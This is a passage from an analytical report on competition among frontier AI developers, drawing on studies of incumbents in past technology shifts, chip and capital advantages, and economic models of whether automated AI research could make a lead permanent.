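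Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers switched between 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives. From this he calculated each firm's profit for any number of competitors. He then estimated the launch costs that would best explain the firms' actual decisions to enter, wait, switch or leave, assuming that they looked ahead and took their rivals into account. He could then use the model to simulate how the industry would have developed with one force removed at a time.

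In the 2013 version, the share of firms that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points higher among newcomers than among incumbents. Without cannibalization, the gap would have fallen to 5.3 points. It would have risen to 16.5 points without the preemptive motive, and to 51.7 points if launching had cost incumbents as much as newcomers. In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap.

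The incumbents were slow to switch even though switching cost them less than it cost newcomers. This weakens the case for blaming organizational habits but doesn't rule them out. The newcomers' higher cost includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami suggests that without it, newcomers may have been the better innovators. The estimate also depends on a model that assumes managers calculate correctly, and up to 43% of the gap may have other causes.

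Timing also mattered a great deal. In the model, an incumbent's chance of switching to the new drives peaked at 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and it was no longer profitable for another to start.

Christensen's usual advice was to give the new technology to a separate unit. Igami's simulation without cannibalization follows this advice almost exactly, splitting each incumbent into a division that sells old drives and one that is free to develop new ones. The second division develops new drives much faster. But the parent still bears the loss when its new product takes sales from its old one, so moving faster doesn't always make it richer.

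### The typesetters' fonts

The makers of typesetting machines did better than the makers of aligners. Typesetting machines composed text for printing, first by casting metal type and later by photography. *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) lists the three big changes in the technology, first to analog phototypesetters, then to phototypesetters with cathode-ray tubes, and then to laser imagesetters. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the industry from 1886 to 1990 and concluded that how incumbents fared against entrants depended on the combination of how much they invested, how good their technology was, and whether they had specialized complementary assets.

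The established typesetting firms invested in the new technologies but, like Kasper, often built inferior machines. Complementary assets still protected many of them. A forecast based only on investment or technical skill would have been wrong about which firms would survive.

Fonts were one such asset. The Lawlers' *Fonts were not always universal* describes how each manufacturer's machines used its own fonts, which helped sell the machines because printers wanted particular typefaces. A font library also kept its value when the machinery changed. Tripsas told the UCSB College of Engineering that she came to the subject through a company founded by former Xerox researchers. The company needed high-quality fonts for its new system and licensed them from Mergenthaler Linotype, which had been licensing typefaces that dated from the 1800s.

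Such protection can end abruptly. In the 1980s the software company Adobe launched PostScript, a computer language for describing printed pages, and designers could make and sell fonts that worked on any machine that supported it. By 1988 anyone with the right desktop software could produce type, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*. Fonts were still valuable, but owning them no longer helped a firm sell typesetting machines.

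### Are these industries typical?

In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), Chandy and Tellis traced the origins of 64 radical innovations across consumer durables and office products, going back to the 19th century. They counted an innovation as radical if it used substantially different technology and gave customers substantially more for their money, and a firm as an incumbent if it had sold the previous generation of the product.

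Over the whole period, outsiders introduced only slightly more of the innovations than incumbents did, and after the Second World War incumbents introduced most of them. This contradicts the common belief that established firms rarely produce anything radical. It is still consistent with Henderson and Clark, because a firm can be first to introduce an innovation and then lose to a competitor, as Kasper lost to Canon in proximity aligners.

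The industry studies can show how established firms fail, but not how often. Henderson and Clark chose photolithography partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study, and Christensen described disk drives as an industry unlike any other in the pace of its changes. Studying industries known for the fall of their leaders makes such failures look more common than they are. Survival rates have to be estimated from samples of leading firms chosen without regard to whether they survived.

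The studies also cover few transitions: four in photolithography, four in disk drives and three in typesetting. With so few, it's hard to separate one cause from another, especially since the losing firms usually had several problems at once. All three industries made machines that customers kept for years, whereas a company that uses an AI model can often switch to another within days.

### A checklist for incumbents

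The studies still agree enough to support five yes-or-no questions about an established firm facing a technological transition. The more answers are yes, the better the firm's chances of survival should be.

1. Does its know-how still apply, including its understanding of how the parts work together?
2. Can it get the new skills it lacks, by learning, hiring or buying them?
3. Would the new product earn it clearly more than it would lose on the old one?
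4. Does it own something that sellers of the new product need and that newcomers can't easily get?
5. Can it afford to be late?

Many incumbents respond late to a new technology. In the theoretical model of *Disruptive Timing*, some firms that can't respond at first can switch later and coexist with the newcomer. Switching late takes money and few old obligations. Bethlehem Steel, one of the companies that King and Baatartogtokh discuss, had little money for anything new because its shrinking workforce had to support the pensions and health care of a growing number of retirees.

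Nobody has tested the five questions together, and they don't deserve equal weight. The third has the best numerical support, but all of it comes from a single industry. The first is the hardest to answer in advance, and Kasper's engineers would have wrongly answered yes.

### Google from the transformer to Gemini 4

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Earlier language models mostly read a text word by word. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once and learns which words are relevant to each other, which makes it practical to train much larger models on many chips. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018. Google used it to interpret search queries. By 2021 Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had demonstrated but not released to the general public when ChatGPT came out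 in November 2022.

Google therefore had the know-how and a working prototype. Its position resembled that of RCA, another of Henderson and Clark's examples. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with such radios, using technology licensed from RCA.

Google had a reason to hold back a chatbot that could cannibalize its search business. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $162 billion of revenue from search in 2022, more than half of its total. Google earns most of that when people click on advertisements beside the search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly gives them less reason to click. OpenAI had no search business to protect. Google's executives, however, said they were cautious because a chatbot that made things up could damage the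 company's reputation. The launch of its chatbot Bard in February 2023 supported this concern. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Either reason could explain the delay, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

After ChatGPT's release, Google could no longer protect its search business by waiting, because people could leave for a chatbot whether or not Google offered one. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, as we would expect from an incumbent with a strong preemptive motive. It announced the merger of its two AI laboratories in April and the first Gemini models in December.

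Catching up in quality took longer. Google first had the top model on the ECI in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. Google could afford the wait because Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022 alone. Its complementary assets also let it offer Gemini to people who had never looked for a chatbot. The feared loss of search income didn't come, at least at first, and search revenue rose to about $198 billion in 2024.

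In late 2022, Google clearly met the checklist's criteria for know-how, complementary assets and the ability to move late. It met the criterion for new skills less clearly, because it had excellent researchers but kept losing them to other companies. It was unwilling to cannibalize its own business before ChatGPT, but more willing afterwards. This is a good result for an incumbent, and Google has remained a frontier developer.

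However, Google has not become the regular leader. Up to June 2026, it had spent only 39 days in first place on the ECI. After that summer's delays and departures, Google rejoined the makers of the strongest public models in the fall with Gemini 4, but by November it was behind Anthropic and OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index.

A checklist drawn up after the fact will fit a famous survivor, so Meta is a useful comparison. In 2024 Meta had capable researchers, plenty of money and billions of users, and chatbots threatened its advertising business less than Google's. It should have scored at least as well as Google on the checklist. Yet Meta fell far behind with Llama 4 in 2025 and needed about a year of heavy spending to move back toward the leading group. The comparison suggests that wealth and complementary assets give a developer more than one chance but don't ensure that its next model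 will be good.

### The shift to reasoning models

The most important technical change since ChatGPT began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. To build one, a developer gives an ordinary language model many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model writes out long attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model also uses much more computing power on each question than an ordinary one.

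The studies above imply different winners in the shift to reasoning models. These models used familiar components, but developers had to combine them in a new way and divide computing power differently between training and answering. If that makes reasoning models an architectural innovation, an entrant should have taken the lead, as in photolithography. If they were a competence-enhancing change, the existing leaders should have introduced them and kept the lead.

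The second prediction was more accurate. OpenAI, already the usual leader, made the breakthrough, and Google DeepMind, which is even older, was the next to take first place. DeepSeek came close but never led, and it wasn't a newcomer either, since it had been training language models since 2023.

Several items on the checklist help explain why established developers survived the shift to reasoning models. Their experience with language models carried over. They could sell the new models to the same customers through the same subscriptions, so the change threatened little of their existing income. The new models' longer answers needed more chips, which favored companies that already had them. DeepSeek also published its method along with its R1 model, so slower developers could learn it cheaply.

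Public testing probably helped too. Kasper dismissed Canon's machine as a copy because it judged the machine by its own criteria. AI developers can hardly make that mistake for long. Anyone could see within days that OpenAI's new models were far better at mathematics, and every competitor ran the same benchmarks. Seeing the problem quickly avoids the delay that hurt Kasper most, although it doesn't solve the problem, as GCA found.

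The shift to reasoning models may have hurt lower-ranked companies more. The two companies that left the top seven between August 2024 and August 2025 were both slow to release such models. Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 without a reasoning version, and Mistral released its first reasoning model only in June. Two companies are too few to establish the cause, and Llama 4 was also weak compared with other non-reasoning models.

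This transition was a mild test for the leaders because they kept the transformer, the data and the customers. The success of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in adapting is therefore only weak evidence that they would also survive a move away from language models.

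## What protects a leading AI developer, and what helps its rivals catch up?

Meta fell behind in 2025 despite having much the same advantages that helped Google survive its late start in chatbots. One reason is that an advantage can keep newcomers out of frontier AI without helping much against established rivals. For instance, OpenAI has far more chips and money than a new company could get, but that didn't stop Anthropic from passing it in revenue.

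### Training budgets that grow with the market

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) quotes an estimate of $130 million for the computing Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, almost as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic's figure covers a year of models and experiments rather than a single model, but training has clearly become more expensive.

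A growing market normally has room for more companies, but the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some don't. A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called sunk costs exogenous if technology determines them, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, and endogenous if companies choose them, such as research and advertising budgets. Spending more on research or advertising wins more customers, and a larger market has more customers to win, so companies raise these budgets as the market grows. A newcomer then has to match them.

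Suppose AI developers together earn $10 billion a year before training costs, and share it equally. If each developer must spend a fixed $1 billion a year on training, ten of them can break even. If their combined earnings grow tenfold, a hundred can break even.

Now suppose that developers choose their own training budgets, and that one with twice a rival's budget earns about 2.8 times as much. If V is the developers' total earnings and x is a developer's budget, then

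a developer's earnings = V × x^1.5 / (the sum of x^1.5 over all developers)

A developer with a share s of the earnings gains 1.5 × s × (1 − s) × V / x dollars from spending one more dollar, and it stops raising its budget when that gain falls to one dollar. With three equal developers, s is one third, so each spends a third of V and earns the same amount. With four, each would spend 28% of V to earn 25%, so all would lose money.

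| Total earnings | Developers, if training costs a fixed $1 billion | Developers, if spending wins customers | Budget of each in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | 3 | $3.3 billion |
| $100 billion | 100 | 3 | $33 billion |

The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration (1.2 would leave room for six developers), and Sutton's own models are more elaborate. He tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where companies advertised heavily, a few of them dominated even the large markets. The theory predicts that there will be few leaders, but it allows for them to be replaced.

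One model can edit text, write software and give health advice, so a developer that spends more on it can win customers in many fields at once. Korinek and Vipra argue that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. They think this helps explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in 2024. But the market is growing too, and they don't know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

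The number of developers has risen so far. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years. Sutton's theory allows for this, because many small companies can operate alongside a few large ones. Investors are also still covering some developers' losses, so it is unclear how many would survive without that support.

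### Chips and data centers

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google alone owns about a quarter, yet it has rarely had the best model. Before SpaceX absorbed it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, and it never led the ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic have held the lead most of the time while using rented chips.

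Owning chips would matter more in a shortage. In June, Mantell and Stewart reported an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. In a shortage, a cloud company that also builds models could keep its chips for itself. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could deny OpenAI the computing power it needed. OpenAI has since added Oracle and CoreWeave as suppliers. Barnett (2026) argues in a law journal that such non-exclusive deals make it hard for any one platform to shut a developer out. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, so by cutting Anthropic off, Google would lose rental income and reduce the value of its own stake.

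Outsiders have a harder time getting enough computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total AI computing power at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five developers in its count used roughly 6 million, which in principle left about 10 million for others. But a newcomer would have needed about 7% of the world total to match Anthropic's share.

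An advantage in chips doesn't last long among the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than any developer was using nine months earlier.

### Access to capital

Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market debut and a simultaneous private share sale, according to Pejic. Its computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, that money would pay for about 32 months of computing. If the bill keeps quadrupling every year, as it has since 2023, the money would last about 13 months.

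Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was well above its computing bill. OpenAI, with less revenue and a far larger operating loss, depends much more on investors. Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing has weakened OpenAI's position. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion, and would probably value OpenAI at well below the $1.25 trillion it last sought in private. A low valuation would bring in less money and damage confidence in OpenAI. Pejic concludes that only Anthropic and Google are still in the race.

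That claim goes too far while OpenAI has a model tied for first place on the ECI. Funding has also shifted between developers before. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and Korinek and Vipra report that it made investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, agree not to fund its rivals. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft, both investors in OpenAI, announced that they would invest in Anthropic. Investors fund the companies they expect to grow, so capital can widen an existing lead, but it can move elsewhere just as quickly. Google is the exception because it can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses.

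The obstacle for a company outside the leading group is the amount of money it needs. Few investors will give $10 billion a quarter to a developer with no customers.

### Data from users

A popular product can generate data that makes it better, which attracts more users, who generate more data. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes how this feedback loop protected the large internet platforms, sometimes against better products, and credits the point to earlier work by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright.

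Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish two ways a company can learn from its users. It can learn from one user how to serve everyone, as when ratings of a chatbot's answers guide the training of the next model. This favors the company with the most users. It can also learn how to serve that one user better, as when a chatbot remembers someone's past projects, which gives that person a reason to stay even if the company is small.

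The evidence that user data protects a leading AI developer is weak. ChatGPT has always had the most users, but OpenAI has repeatedly lost first place on the ECI and has also lost its lead in revenue. Korinek and Vipra say that conversations with users are not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a laggard can gain more from a data loop than the leader if each additional batch of data improves a model less than the one before. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) goes further and calls fears of a data monopoly overstated.

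Data from a developer's other products may be worth more. The legal scholar Hovenkamp points out that a company can use what it learns from one product to improve its others, which favors Google and Meta. Newcomers also find the web less open than OpenAI did. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace such text with data from their own models, but generating it takes computing power, which newcomers also lack.

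### How easily customers leave

Businesses that pay for direct access to a model can usually replace it easily. Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack* that software tools now send requests to whichever developer's model the customer prefers. Cursor, a popular programming tool, combines models from several developers. Economic theory predicts that when products are this similar and switching is this easy, competition will push prices down toward the cost of serving one more request, leaving little to pay for training.

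Narayanan and Kapur put expected investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years at a 5% profit margin, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

Anthropic has benefited from how easily customers can switch developers, though the same customers could also leave Anthropic. It now gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, according to figures Pejic takes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

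Developers are trying to make it harder for customers to leave by selling whole products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI agent designed to work more like a colleague than a tool. An agent that works with every team in a company gradually accumulates knowledge of how the company operates. A customer that replaced the agent would lose that knowledge unless it could move it elsewhere.

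*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how experience with one developer's AI models can discourage customers from switching to a rival. A company that builds an application on a model learns the model's strengths and failures, which makes it cheaper to keep using models from the same family. If this effect is strong enough, the developer does best by charging little at first, so that customers use the model a lot and then find it expensive to leave. The strategy works less well if customers can apply most of their experience to a rival's model. Switching costs are low at present, and whether they ever protect a single leader will depend on how much of that experience customers can carry over.

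Consumers are more loyal, mostly out of habit, and their loyalty has protected ChatGPT more than the quality of its models has. But distribution has helped Google's Gemini, a challenger, more than it has helped ChatGPT.

### Methods and people

Before ChatGPT, AI laboratories published most of their methods. They now keep many secret, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. But Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that neither secrecy nor patents will keep competitors out for long.

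OpenAI didn't disclose how it had trained its reasoning model o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek still published a working method for training reasoning models four months later. An idea is easier to rediscover once someone has shown that it works. A secret method may therefore keep a developer ahead for a few months, which is longer than most model leads last but not permanent.

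Leaks have mattered less than their fame suggests. An internal Google memo leaked in May 2023 argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors, and that developers of open models would beat them both. Methods did spread quickly, as the memo predicted, but no open-weight model has led the ECI.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory and start at another the following week. This should help developers that are behind, and it probably helped Meta, which hired many researchers from OpenAI and Google in 2025 and returned to the edge of the leading group the next year.

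Staff mobility makes rich developers more alike, but it helps poorer companies less. According to Korinek and Vipra, researchers want to work with other good researchers and plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Sometimes a larger company removes a small developer altogether by hiring its staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid the start-up $650 million for a license.

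### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can ask a competitor's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, and most leading developers forbid it in their terms of use. It can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn a small Meta model into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, by training it on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model.

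Cheap copies of a leading model, made by training a weaker model on its answers, can look better than they are. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that human raters liked the copies' answers, but that the copies had mainly picked up the leading model's style and had hardly improved on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

Later efforts have been much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't tell how much this improved the three companies' models. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag because the follower learns from the answers of a model that another company paid to develop, but it is a poor way to take the lead because it only works on models that already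 exist.

### Cheaper computing and open-weight models

Falling costs help followers in a similar way. In figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, the computing power used to train the largest models grew 4.1-fold a year and spending on it grew 3.09-fold, so each unit of computing became about a quarter cheaper every year. Better methods reduced costs more than cheaper computing did. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

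If both trends hold, a model that cost $130 million to train would cost about $35 million to match a year later and $9 million after two years. The leader benefits from the same savings but spends them on a better model, so matching its latest model keeps getting more expensive even as its earlier ones get cheaper to match. This is probably the main reason many developers are only months behind the leader but few are in front.

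Open-weight models save followers even more, because anyone can start from a finished model. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models published by other people. Open models also compete on price. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* gives an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4% of the revenue. If so, closed models bring in about 12 times as much for the same amount of work, which suggests that many customers will still pay more for the best model, or at least for a convenient one.

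The supply of open models depends on companies that can afford to give them away. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that released them to weaken its competitors, and they had Meta in mind. They rightly doubted that this would last, as Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Chinese developers have taken over Meta's role.

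### Chip controls

American export controls had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, since this didn't involve importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes this harder by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

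The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind the frontier at release. If its successors are equally far behind at release, Moonshot's lag just before each new release would grow from about ten months to more than 16.

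The rule is too new to have shown any effect, and much depends on how many licenses the government grants. China is also spending heavily on chips of its own. Even a strict rule would not help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, because it protects all American developers equally. It might also help them all by weakening the cheap open-weight models that hold down prices.

### One winner or several?

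Korinek and Vipra see two ways a single company could come to dominate AI. Training costs could grow faster than the market, or the leader could use its own models to build better ones faster than anyone else. They don't predict either, and in 2024 they described competition as fierce. Their best example was xAI, which had one of the top three chatbots in a public ranking 17 months after its founding. They took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

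Azoulay and colleagues expect a small group of established companies to keep control through six complementary assets: computing, the ability to run models for many customers, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data, and data from users. Newcomers would depend on these companies' models to build applications, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google.

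Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, also take the risk of monopoly seriously. Their theory attributes the risk to companies learning from their users, rather than to training costs or chips. If it applies to AI, a company could keep its customers after its model was no longer the best. The OECD cites Hagiu and Wright, along with Korinek and Vipra, on how data loops and customer lock-in can add to a first mover's advantage. Korinek and Vipra give user data less weight, while Azoulay and colleagues treat it as one asset among several.

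Narayanan and Kapur share the worry about lock-in but think the models themselves will stay competitive. Their view best describes the industry so far. Training costs, chips and capital mainly protect the leading group from everyone else. Among the leaders, neither capital nor switching costs have yet kept one company in front, though capital may soon separate OpenAI from its two main rivals, and switching costs could one day protect whichever company has the most business customers.

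Azoulay and colleagues were right that a few companies would dominate, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top while renting chips from the large companies that were expected to hold them back. xAI also joined the leaders, but then fell behind and became part of a much larger company. No developer has repeated its entry since. Of the seven top-ranked developers in August 2026, three (xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek) were founded in 2023, and none is younger.

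## Could AI that does AI research make a lead permanent?

Ordinary advantages of scale haven't kept any AI developer in front for long. Many people in the industry expect this to change once AI systems can do AI research themselves. The developer with the best model would then also have the best researchers, in as many copies as its chips could run. They would build a better model, which would do better research, and so on. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* draws the common conclusion that the first company to automate its research stands to gain a decisive advantage.

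That conclusion depends on what the other companies are doing. Suppose Alder and Birch each gain 14 ECI points a year, and Alder is three months (3.5 points) ahead. At a score of 180, a model becomes good enough to double the speed of its developer's research. Alder reaches 180 first and gains 7 points in the next three months. Then Birch reaches 180, and its research speed doubles too. Alder is now 7 points ahead, twice as far as before, but Birch is still three months behind.

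Automated research can therefore widen a lead in capability without lengthening it in time. Alder would need another advantage, such as extra chips or a method that Birch can't find, to put Birch more months behind. Birch can catch up only if Alder has a setback or Alder's methods leak. If progress ever reaches a ceiling, Birch will get there three months after Alder and the lead will disappear.

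### A model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, presents a mathematical model of self-reinforcing leads. The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (technology), how widely they use it (deployment), and how many chips and data centers they have to run it on (hardware). These gaps, together with ordinary capital, determine the gap in income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

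The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps depend only on each other:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. A negative λx means the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. A positive λx means better AI speeds up AI research, so a larger technology gap grows faster. The other terms link the gaps, because economies learn from using AI (β), use AI more when it is better (ρ), and spend some of their extra income on chips (μ).

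If there are enough chips, a lead grows without limit when

βρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is how fast copying and saturated markets erode the lead. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The loop has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for erosion, so the gaps roughly double every year. A leader that is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be 21% ahead after one year, 47% after two and more than 100% after three. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, the loop has a strength of 0.005 and erosion 0.0625, so the lead fades.

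A shortage of chips slows the flywheel. If hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, the gaps in the same example double in about four and a half years instead of one. But the shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower. A leader that keeps spending its extra income on chips can stay ahead in hardware, and then the shortage holds back the follower more than the leader.

In this model, a lead always grows if λx is positive. Sytsma assumes that λz is negative, so a positive λx makes λx × λz negative, and even the weakest loop exceeds that product.

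### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, for 20 simulated years each. The gaps closed in about 20% of the runs. The leader became 100 times richer than the follower in another 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital moved. This requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

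A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. This suggests that the feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts, while its initial size mostly determines how soon it becomes overwhelming.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Investment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel alone produced it in two. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* for a wider audience.

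Sytsma then repeated the runs that had reached the 100-fold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows the leader's research and use of AI. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented the 100-fold gap.

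| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting sooner helps. Strong denial prevents the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs if the follower starts early enough.

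The last column is based on only about 80 runs. The figures in the middle column are low partly because the responses are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and Sytsma allowed values up to 0.50, so in most of these runs the technology keeps reinforcing itself whatever the follower does.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was above zero in 62.5% of the runs. Those runs assume from the start that technology is self-reinforcing, and all of them diverged. More than half of the other runs converged.

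The choice of range strongly affects the headline results. About 78% of the self-reinforcing runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If only 20% of the runs had assumed self-reinforcement, the share reaching the gap would have been about 20% instead of 51%. Sytsma states that the simulations are not forecasts.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* By their figures, AI software has recently been improving as fast as if developers' computing power doubled every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. They think that full automation of research could make this three to six times faster. Sytsma took a speed-up of four and assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with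 the leader:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader is a guess. If only a tenth did, the limit would be 0.21, and 41% of the draws would be self-reinforcing.

The conversion is also rough, because a fourfold speed-up adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic gap each year, while a positive λx makes the gap grow in proportion to its size. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both well on the way to automating theirs.

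Sytsma designed the model for economies, so applying it to companies raises further problems. A country's investment in chips depends heavily on its income, but a company can spend investors' money and rent chips from a competitor. Researchers also move between companies much more easily than between rival powers. The model has no third parties, while a frontier developer has several rivals, any of which might overtake it.

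The follower in the model also doesn't try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap could grow very large but not without limit. AI developers do seem to respond this way, at least on LM Arena, where they improved most in the categories in which they trailed. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which feedbacks could make a lead permanent than for estimating how likely this is for Anthropic or OpenAI.

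### Do improvements get harder faster than researchers multiply?

Eth and Davidson ask whether research would keep accelerating even if developers got no new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that software efficiency has just doubled in six months, and that this doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the researchers will finish the next in four and a half months and the one after that in less than three and a half. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the next will take seven and a half months, and progress will slow down.

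Eth and Davidson consider acceleration plausible because past research on AI software seems to have produced large enough gains to support it. But the evidence is thin. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to settle it. One difficulty is that software improved while developers were also buying far more chips, so it is hard to tell from the record what better ideas would have achieved alone.

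Even if research accelerates, that alone doesn't determine who wins. A follower on the same path could remain the same number of months behind, as with Alder and Birch.

### How much AI research do machines do now?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. In May 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the vast majority of people its author met at these companies coded entirely through AI systems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI also calculated that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

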